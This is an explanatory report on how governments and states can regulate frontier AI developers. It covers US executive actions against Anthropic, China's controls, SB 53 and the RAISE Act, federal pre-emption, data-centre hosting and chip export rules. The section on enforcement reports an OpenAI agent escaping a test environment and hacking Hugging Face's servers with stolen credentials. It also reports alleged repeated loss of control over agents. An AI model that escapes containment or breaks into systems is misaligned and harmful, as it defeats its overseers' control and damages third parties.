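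The federal appeals court in Washington considered the label under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. It refused to suspend the label in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution, since weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

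The rulings appear to let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own purchasing while contractors use it for other work. That is a serious loss to Anthropic, which told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. But Hegseth did not get what he had asked for, because Anthropic kept its two restrictions and sued. In June, however, Anthropic took only hours to obey a letter with a much weaker legal basis, because each day of disobedience could have brought criminal charges.

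The administration has since extended its contracting position to AI companies generally. Chatham House reports that it issued a national security directive on 5 June telling agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

### Voluntary testing and informal requests

Ten days before its letter to Anthropic, the administration had taken a gentler, voluntary approach. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump called on AI companies to submit new models for 30 days of government safety testing before general release. Officials had reportedly planned on 90 days but shortened the period after lobbying. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

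Anthropic wanted something firmer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. After the June order, the company repeated its support for such a power, provided it came from a statute with a fair and transparent process.

Officials soon showed that they could delay a release without an order. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 was partially released, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had shown officials what the models could do, and it limited the launch at their request. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a short-term step toward wider availability in the following weeks.

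OpenAI did not have to agree, but a competitor had turned down a similar request two weeks earlier and lost its two best models the same day, which must have made refusing look risky. Informal requests are also harder to challenge than orders. Anthropic's customer could sue over Lutnick's letter, but a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 had no government order to challenge, only OpenAI's own decision.

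However, developers do not always do everything officials ask. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, after their models found weaknesses in encryption methods, and to leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

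### China's hold on its own developers

China has codified some of the powers that American officials had to improvise. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) cite China and European states as evidence that a government can regulate AI at home without stifling competition.

The most routine Chinese control is registration. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a service that could sway opinion. Under a 2024 technical document, companies must test their own services with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, including some about subverting state power, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The agency had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

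Registration is a condition for selling in China, so it works much like a market regulator's rule. The Measures do not cover companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. A Beijing laboratory could therefore train a model and sell it only abroad without registering it.

China's technology export rules apply to its AI developers. The Ministry of Commerce keeps a catalogue of technologies that need a licence before anyone transfers them out of the country, whether by sale, investment or technical cooperation. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministry added technology for recommending content to individual users, so ByteDance could no longer sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm without the Chinese government's permission. The rules have not stopped Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI from giving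 away open-weight models.

Chinese law also allows the authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country if their departure might harm national security. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Neither report is backed by a published rule, so it is hard to say how many people such restrictions affect. They are roughly the reverse of the US deemed-export rule, which controls what foreigners can learn inside the United States but leaves American engineers free to travel.

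The Chinese government intervened in the sale of Manus even after the company had moved its headquarters abroad. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in many steps, built on other companies' models. In 2025 it moved its headquarters from China to Singapore and let most of its Chinese staff go. In December Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the deal complied with China's rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two co-founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

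Beijing blocked the sale of Manus to an American company even though Manus had become a Singaporean company. Its founders were Chinese citizens who were in China at the time, and it had developed its product there. Manus was much easier to move than a frontier developer because it had no large clusters of chips and did not train its own frontier models, but moving did not put it out of the Chinese government's reach.

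### Whether a developer can leave the United States

An American developer that disliked its treatment in 2026 might also think of moving. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could stop it with powers he already has. The essay is about a company that wants to escape American control completely. Such a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad, because the government could still reach it if it kept renting servers from Amazon in Virginia.

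Redwood Research argues that the president could use export rules to stop a developer from moving its advanced AI chips abroad, without asking Congress. The rules cover these chips, and physically taking one out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it. Smuggling the chips out would not work, because smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time and a frontier developer would need millions.

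An AI company that moved out of the United States could leave its chips behind and buy new ones, but chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software. The US government could threaten to cut off that access for any manufacturer that supplied the company.

The president may also be able to block the transactions a company would need to make in order to move abroad, such as paying foreign landlords, setting up foreign subsidiaries and transferring assets to them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets him block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he declares an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad. Redwood Research thinks that frontier AI leaving American control would qualify as such a threat. Violating the president's order, or helping someone violate it, is a crime, which would deter the banks, shipping companies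 and cloud providers the company would need.

This is the same statute that Christakis thought a poor basis for the June shutdown. The two views are compatible because he was considering a ban on Americans using an American product at home, where it is hard to find anything foreign, whereas a relocation always involves a foreign party. His point about informational materials could still give a departing company an argument over its model weights, but the government could instead rely on export law, under which weights are the clearest case of controlled technology.

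A company that left the United States would lose its American bank accounts and investors. Most foreign banks would also refuse it, because nearly every large international bank wants to do business in the United States, and it would struggle even to pay salaries. Its leaders could abandon everything and start again abroad with their own money and what they remember, but Redwood Research doubts that this would be enough to catch up with the companies that stayed. Anyone who took the weights illegally would be exposed when a very capable model appeared without a long training run.

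The last step of the argument is a prediction that the government would have the political will to act if a developer tried to leave. A departure would dominate the news, and Redwood Research compares it to Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. Officials of both parties treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. The United States has also pressured allies before, for instance by using sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran.

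The legal steps of this argument are stronger than the political one, since a future president might not want to stop a company from moving to London. The events of June do support the political step, because the administration acted against a leading American company within a day of hearing about a disputed flaw. It is unlikely to be more patient with a company that tried to leave. The United States' large share of the world's AI compute also supports the assumption that developers depend on American chips, although Redwood Research had no good figures on where each company's computing happens.

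If a home government can stop a developer from leaving, the developer cannot use the threat of leaving to resist regulation. Redwood Research notes that a president can more easily keep a company in the country than nationalise it, because a president cannot seize private property without Congress.

Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* reaches a similar conclusion from the European side. He wrote it in March 2026, when some Europeans were talking about inviting Anthropic to move after its quarrel with the Pentagon. He thought they were treating Anthropic as a software company whose engineers might prefer Paris to San Francisco, when its supply of chips and capital was what mattered.

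Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at a single American project, while the EU's entire public stock of AI computing was about 57,000 chips. The comparison is rough because the chips differ in speed, but adjusting for speed would not close the gap. The EU's planned "gigafactories" would not open before 2028. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares in New York, where it could raise far more money than in London.

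Leicht also argues that a loud public invitation would hurt Anthropic. Washington knows that the company cannot leave, so the offer would give Anthropic no bargaining power, and it would have to decline publicly to avoid looking disloyal.

He thinks allied democracies should try instead to attract a sizeable minority of American developers' computing, business and government work. They could offer long-term government contracts, investment from pension and sovereign wealth funds, quick permits for data centres and their own power plants, lower taxes, and looser rules on training data. A country with some of a developer's assets on its soil could then penalise the developer for breaking a promise of access.

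A local data center would not have protected anyone's access on 12 June. Lutnick's letter bound Anthropic as an American company and applied to exports anywhere in the world, so the model would have been shut off on a server in Norway as well as on one in Ohio. Norway could have retaliated by withholding the building or its electricity, but ordering Anthropic to restore the model would have meant asking its staff to commit a crime in the United States.

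Leicht accepts that the US government would have to tolerate such a plan. He advises allies to present it as investment in American companies and to leave the United States the right to limit which technology goes abroad.

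## US state laws and the location of developers within the United States

California also has many of the powers of a home government. Like every US state, it has its own legislature, courts and attorney general, a chief lawyer who can sue companies on the public's behalf. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so state officials can demand their documents, question their staff and pursue their assets through a local court. A foreign country that passed an identical law would need American help to do the same.

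Some of this power comes from laws that are not about AI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and California's attorney general supervises the use of charitable assets. When OpenAI planned to restructure, Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated for a year and a half. The California Attorney General's Office reported in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that OpenAI had made concessions on safety and on its charitable assets, and had promised to stay in California.

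### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California and New York have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. In March 2026 she signed a rewritten version that is much closer to California's law. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

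California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations, including those used to refine the model later. That many calculations would take 100,000 H100 chips about 12 days at their theoretical peak speed. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the duties fall on large developers, and the main penalties apply only to them. New York uses the same thresholds.

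Both laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

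A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. The laws let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, but it must follow its own framework, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

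Under SB 53, the developer must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. This covers models the company has never sold, which a market regulator would have trouble finding out about. The law also forbids developers to punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general.

Neither law lets officials reject a model because it is too dangerous. The main differences are in timing, scope and penalties:

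| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Link to the state | None mentioned | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
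| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York also requires large developers to file a statement every two years listing their offices and main owners, and to pay a share of the costs of the new state office, which can write further rules.

The penalties are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic, for example, earned about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer probably has more to fear from bad publicity or from court orders under other laws.

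### Whether moving to Texas would help

A developer could not escape either law just by moving its headquarters to Texas. SB 53's coverage depends on how much compute a developer used, not on where it is located or does business. Read literally, the law covers companies in Austin and Hangzhou as well as San Francisco. California's courts normally presume that state laws do not govern conduct entirely outside the state, so they would probably look for a link to California, such as customers there.

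New York's law, as amended by the State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. No leading American developer has its headquarters there, so New York mostly regulates companies based elsewhere that offer their models in the state. A company in Texas could avoid the law only by withdrawing its models from New York.

States already try to apply their laws to AI companies based in other states. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state circuit court (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). In April that year xAI, by then part of the Texas company SpaceX, asked a court to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). xAI would have had little reason to sue if it could have ignored Colorado's law.

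Moving to Texas would still make it harder for California to enforce its laws against a developer. A state's courts can hear almost any claim against a company headquartered there, but a claim against an outside company must relate to that company's dealings with the state. California investigators would also need a Texas court's help to make employees in Texas testify.

These obstacles are much smaller than those a foreign government faces. The US Constitution generally obliges state courts to honour each other's judgments, although some courts have refused to collect another state's penalties. For regulators, it matters much more whether a developer is in the United States than which state it is in.

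### Enforcement so far

Complaints under SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, that it was confident it had complied. In September the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, complained about OpenAI's Astra models, saying the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and Bonta does not appear to have announced any so far.

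California Attorney General Bonta's largest case against an AI developer arose from a July 2026 hack, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

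California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports on the incident.

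Bonta argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance and that it broke California's law against unfair and unlawful business practices. Both claims rest on laws that apply to all kinds of companies. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow by comparison. A hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage counts only if, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, the model used deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

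The case also shows that even a developer's home state can find it hard to get information. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. Bonta can at least ask a judge in the same city to settle the question, which a regulator in Oslo could not easily do.

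### What the Constitution allows

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. Lawyers call this rule the dormant commerce clause.

This rule leaves states room to regulate companies based in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat local and outside developers alike, and they mostly require companies to write and publish documents, so a challenge on these grounds would be difficult. The RAISE Act applies only to models with a link to New York, which may make it a little easier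 to defend than SB 53.

xAI has tried another constitutional argument, against a separate California law that makes companies describe their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 is less exposed to this argument because it lets developers black out trade secrets in what they publish.

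Federal pre-emption is the bigger threat to both laws. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. California can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

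### The executive order of December 2025

Congress had already refused to block state AI laws before President Trump tried to block them by executive order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another Republican attempt that November, which also failed.

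On 11 December, Trump signed an order calling for a single national standard that would override conflicting state laws. The order directed the administration to work with Congress on the standard, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*.

A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal funding, including broadband grants, from states whose AI laws conflicted with the policy, according to the summary *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

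The order did not stop either frontier law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later and the final version in March. SB 53 took effect on schedule. The funding threat may have discouraged other states, but this is hard to measure because there is no record of bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

### Federal bills in 2026

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Three proposals would have overridden state laws in different ways.

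In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) report. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be obvious targets. In exchange, leading American developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

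According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a Senate draft bill from September would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. It would also let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

Anthropic privately circulated its own draft bill in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would require the government to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. Safety advocates thought this weaker than the main bill in Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A year earlier, the company had supported SB 53, according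 to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, while several technology industry groups opposed it.

A narrowly worded version of such a clause could replace SB 53's reporting rules without affecting Bonta's nuisance suit, while a broad one might end both. Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026.

### One national rule or several state ones

People who want a single national rule point out that a model released in San Francisco is usually available in every state the same day. If California regulates the developer, legislators elected only by Californians are setting rules for the whole country. Developers could also face fifty sets of state rules. California accepts this reasoning within its own borders, since SB 53 overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The federal government has intelligence agencies and weapons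 experts that states lack.

One argument for state action is that Congress has not passed a law of its own. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties told Congress that states must be free to use existing laws and develop new ones to protect people, especially children, from AI, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). If Congress blocked state laws before writing federal rules, developers could go years without either. State regulators also provide a check on the federal government, which was Anthropic's customer, regulator and opponent in court in the same year.

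The complaint that state rules conflict is weak against the California and New York laws, because New York rewrote its act to match California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will normally meet both deadlines. The complaint would be stronger if many more states wrote their own rules.

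The best argument for a federal law is that it could stop the release of a dangerous model, which neither state law can do. Congress could create that power and leave the states' reporting rules in place.

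## What a country gains by hosting data centres

A country without a frontier AI developer can still host the computers that developers depend on. Malaysia, Norway and the United Arab Emirates host data centres, and officials there can enter them without permission from the US or China.

### What a host government can do

A host government has a lot of bargaining power before construction starts, because the company needs planning permission and usually a connection to the electricity grid. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries and estimates that a one-year delay would cost the owner of an American site about $550 million, more than the owner would lose if the site's electricity price doubled. A government that approves projects quickly can therefore ask for a lot in return, such as clean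 energy, investment in the grid or tax commitments.

Governments that approve projects slowly have less to bargain with. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the Emirates, excluding delays from the war with Iran, and 42 months in Germany. Richardson and colleagues compiled 775 data centre projects abroad and found that 12% had reported setbacks such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers. The usual causes were politics or regulation in the host country, and shortages of money, energy, skilled staff or chips.

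Once a data centre is running, the host country can tax the operator, inspect the site and require residents' data to stay in the country. It can also make cloud companies check their customers. If Norway required them to report anyone who rented more than 10,000 AI chips at once, officials would hear about a large training run without having to understand the model. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins suggest in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a host could also demand an audit of the algorithms and data before training begins. They note that Norway already makes data centre operators register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

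The harshest measures a host government can take are cutting the power and seizing the equipment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so even a short blackout would be expensive. Seizure would cost the owner more, since chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the cost of building an AI data centre. But owners replace this equipment every three to six years, and a government that had seized one set of chips would struggle to buy the next.

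A host country also has trouble finding out what a data centre's chips are doing. The electricity meter shows roughly how many are running, but a data centre drawing 50 megawatts could be training a chatbot, answering its users' questions or choosing which videos to recommend. The operator knows which customer rented which chips and for how long, so officials who want to know more need the operator's records.

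### Training and running models

A frontier training run can last for weeks or months. It is hard to hide, and few other sites could run it. If the host country cut the power halfway through, the developer could resume from a saved copy of the unfinished model, but only after finding another cluster of similar size.

Before a training run starts, developers can choose almost any country to host it, because the distance between the chips and the engineers matters little. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that training stayed concentrated in the United States partly because developers elsewhere could usually send their training work to American data centres without losing much performance. Strict rules on training might therefore lead developers to train elsewhere, leaving a country with no training to regulate.

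Inference is easier to move than training once it is under way, as long as the developer has spare chips elsewhere. But the developer has more reason to keep inference close to users. A voice assistant feels slow if its servers are on another continent, moving data long distances costs money, and a hospital may not be allowed to send patient records abroad. A host country that wants lasting influence can probably rely more on inference for local customers than on a training run, because the next run might go elsewhere.

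### Which countries have the chips

Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the first map of AI chips in the public cloud, meaning computers that anyone can rent. They used the websites and customer menus of six companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) to record which of five Nvidia chips each "cloud region" offered. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres that a customer can choose by location. They treated the A100 and H100 as suited to training, and the older V100 as mainly useful for running finished models. They also interviewed ten experts.

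They published the study in 2024, using data from October 2023. They found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries:

- Seventeen countries had chips suited to training: the United States, China and 15 others. Of those 15, all but India were in the Global North.
- Thirteen had only the older chips. All but Switzerland were in the Global South.
- The remaining countries, including some with cloud regions, had no AI chips in the public cloud.

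Only nine regions offered the H100, then the best chip available. Eight of them were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) is a second census by the same researchers, with three European cloud companies added. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the census found 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. Some of the growth since the first census comes from the wider coverage. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips in the public cloud, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

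Neither census counts the chips in each region, a number the cloud companies keep secret, so the number of regions is a poor guide to a country's compute. The second census found 27 regions with AI chips in the EU and 26 in the United States, although the United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and the EU less than 5%. Australia, Italy and South Korea all had chips suited to training in 2023, yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that none of the three had a major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. A university in Milan could train a modest model in the local cloud region, but the Italian government could not stop a frontier training run by closing that region.

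### Cloud operators as a hold on data centres abroad

A data centre's operator has a home government too. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that in the second census American companies ran 87 of the regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. Only 26 of these regions were in the United States, so American companies must have run at least 61 in other countries. The EU had 27, of which non-European companies must have run at least 21.

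This gives the operator's home government a way to regulate AI beyond its own territory. The US government could, for example, order Microsoft to record who rents large amounts of computing power at any of its sites, check developers' claims about their training runs against those records, and stop serving developers that break the rules. Richardson and colleagues point out that such orders could cover chips already in use abroad. Export controls, by contrast, work mainly by blocking new shipments.

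By one estimate, the United States could have a legal claim over about 76% of the world's computing capacity, because the data centres are either on its soil or run by American companies. The estimate starts with the 54% that one market research firm placed on American soil and adds 48% of the rest, which is the share by value that American companies operate. Replacing the 54% with Epoch AI's figure of 72% for AI chips would raise the total to about 85%. Both totals are rough, partly because good data on Chinese data centres is scarce.

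A legal claim may still conflict with the host country's law. If Malaysia forbade cloud companies operating there to hand over customer records that the United States demanded, Microsoft's staff in Kuala Lumpur could not obey both governments. Richardson and colleagues expect the United States to have to negotiate with host countries, as it did over the CLOUD Act. Most other governments rarely face this problem because they have no large cloud company to give orders to.

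Some companies sell "sovereign" services to countries that worry about depending on foreign companies. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* looked at what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer. These products give a country more control over its data and computing infrastructure, but they often only change the form of its dependence on foreign companies.

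### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In October 2023, the Emirates had three cloud regions, none of which had AI chips. Three years later, the Abu Dhabi company G42 was building a campus there with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. One gigawatt of it, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* and the Carnegie researchers. The partners said in May 2025, when they announced Stargate UAE, that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the first two buildings, which total 200 megawatts, were complete by early December 2026.

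The chips come from American companies, so the campus needs American permission. The Commerce Department set the current terms in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July. It still requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to the Emirates or to transfer them within the country, but it exempts three groups:

- Government agencies of the Emirates, including the armed forces, are exempt. State-owned companies and government contractors are not.
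- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- G42 and its cloud business Core42 are exempt until 6 April 2027.

The exemption applies only if every final recipient and user of the chips is on the list, so G42 would need a licence to pass some of its servers to an unlisted Emirati bank. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that separate restrictions still apply to companies with headquarters in China, and to training models for them for use in weapons or military intelligence. Critics still worry that G42 could rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026).

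The expiry date pressures G42 to become an American company. If it does not, it must apply for a new approval, and the Commerce Secretary will decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. By September, G42 was in early talks about taking on an American majority owner or creating a new company in the United States, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026). Either step would give Washington more authority over the company building the campus. The Emirates would keep the land and the power supply but give up some control over their leading AI company in exchange for chips.

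The deadline is a greater threat to G42 than to the campus. The approvals for OpenAI and Oracle have no expiry date, so the two companies could presumably keep importing chips for their own use there.

The table shows what each government could do if they fell out.

| Action | United Arab Emirates | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Close the site or cut its power | Yes, through local officials and state-owned utilities | No |
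| Seize the chips | Yes | No, but it could refuse to replace them |
| Stop new chips from arriving | Yes, at customs | Yes, by removing a company from the exempt list |
| Stop OpenAI and Oracle from operating the site | Yes, by expelling them | Very probably, by giving orders to the companies at home |
| Withdraw an OpenAI model | Yes, but only by blocking it locally | Probably, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026 |
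| Make OpenAI restore a withdrawn model | Only by threatening its local assets | Yes, by lifting its own order |

Either the United States or the Emirates could shut down the campus, but the Emirates would have trouble running it alone. Even if they seized the servers with a working model on them, the model would soon fall behind because OpenAI would stop updating it. The United States would lose a large data centre but could build others.

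A country that hosts data centres has to protect them as well as regulate them. Iran's military has publicly threatened the campus, although Iran has no legal authority over it. The price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, after fighting broke out between the United States and Iran, according to one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite.

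### Whether 10% of the world's inference capacity gives global leverage

Leicht thinks hosting data centres could give middle-sized countries power well beyond their borders. He argues that if a country could take 10% of the world's inference compute offline, prices would jump everywhere and other countries would suffer. He compares it to members of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, which have gained bargaining power from single-digit shares of the world's oil. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly think that a single-digit share of AI infrastructure would be enough to do real harm, if the threat to switch it off were credible.

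The history of oil gives the idea some support. In late 1973 Arab producers took about 7% of the world's oil off the market, and the price roughly quadrupled within months.

Only the United States and perhaps China have 10% of the world's AI compute, and Europe as a whole has about 5%. Leicht's figure is for inference alone, which makes it easier to reach. If inference takes half of all AI compute, a group of countries with 5% of the total could have 10% of inference by using their chips almost entirely for that. Europe might therefore just qualify if all its governments agreed to switch off their data centres together. Leicht acknowledges that countries would have to coordinate their share, and that they would struggle to divide the benefits because only some of them would get the data centres and the tax revenue.

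If all 5 gigawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus had been ready at the start of 2026, the campus would have been about a sixth of the world's capacity. The 200 megawatts completed by December made up less than 1% of it, and the world's total will probably be much larger by the time G42 finishes the rest.

A bigger weakness in the comparison with oil is that AI developers can replace lost inference chips with chips from other work, because the chips that train models can usually run them too. Suppose half of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 were doing inference. If 10% of those were lost, developers and cloud companies could replace all 800,000 by reassigning a tenth of the chips doing other jobs, such as training and advertising. Their research would slow down, but many customers would notice little.

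Chips are scarce, so the companies with spare ones would charge more for them during the switch. Prices would probably rise for a while, but by much less than oil prices did in 1973.

Carrying out the threat would also hurt the host more than an embargo hurts an oil producer, because oil left in the ground can be sold later, but chips become obsolete even while idle. The host would lose tax revenue, and its own residents might lose services. Leicht notes that nobody abroad would care if the French government switched off its own data centres, so the threat only works with chips that frontier developers use. Many of those belong to American companies, and Washington could respond by refusing to send more. Developers would also hesitate to build in that country again, so a host could probably use the threat only once.

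A host country with far less than 10% of the world's capacity can put pressure on a single developer. By the Carnegie estimate, a gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips brings in about $2 billion a month, roughly a third of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company that depended on a site that size would listen carefully to the government that controlled the site's electricity. Once Stargate UAE is complete, Emirati officials could use this leverage to hold OpenAI to a contract or a price. They would be much less likely to get a model that the US government had ordered OpenAI to withhold.

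## Export controls on AI chips

The campus in Abu Dhabi needs American permission for its chips, although TSMC makes almost all of them in Taiwan. The Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick also used against Anthropic in June 2026, require this permission. Applying the regulations to a chip is less controversial than applying them to a chatbot, because somebody clearly ships the chip from one place to another. It is less obvious how American law applies to a shipment from Taiwan to a third country.

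### One chip from California to Malaysia

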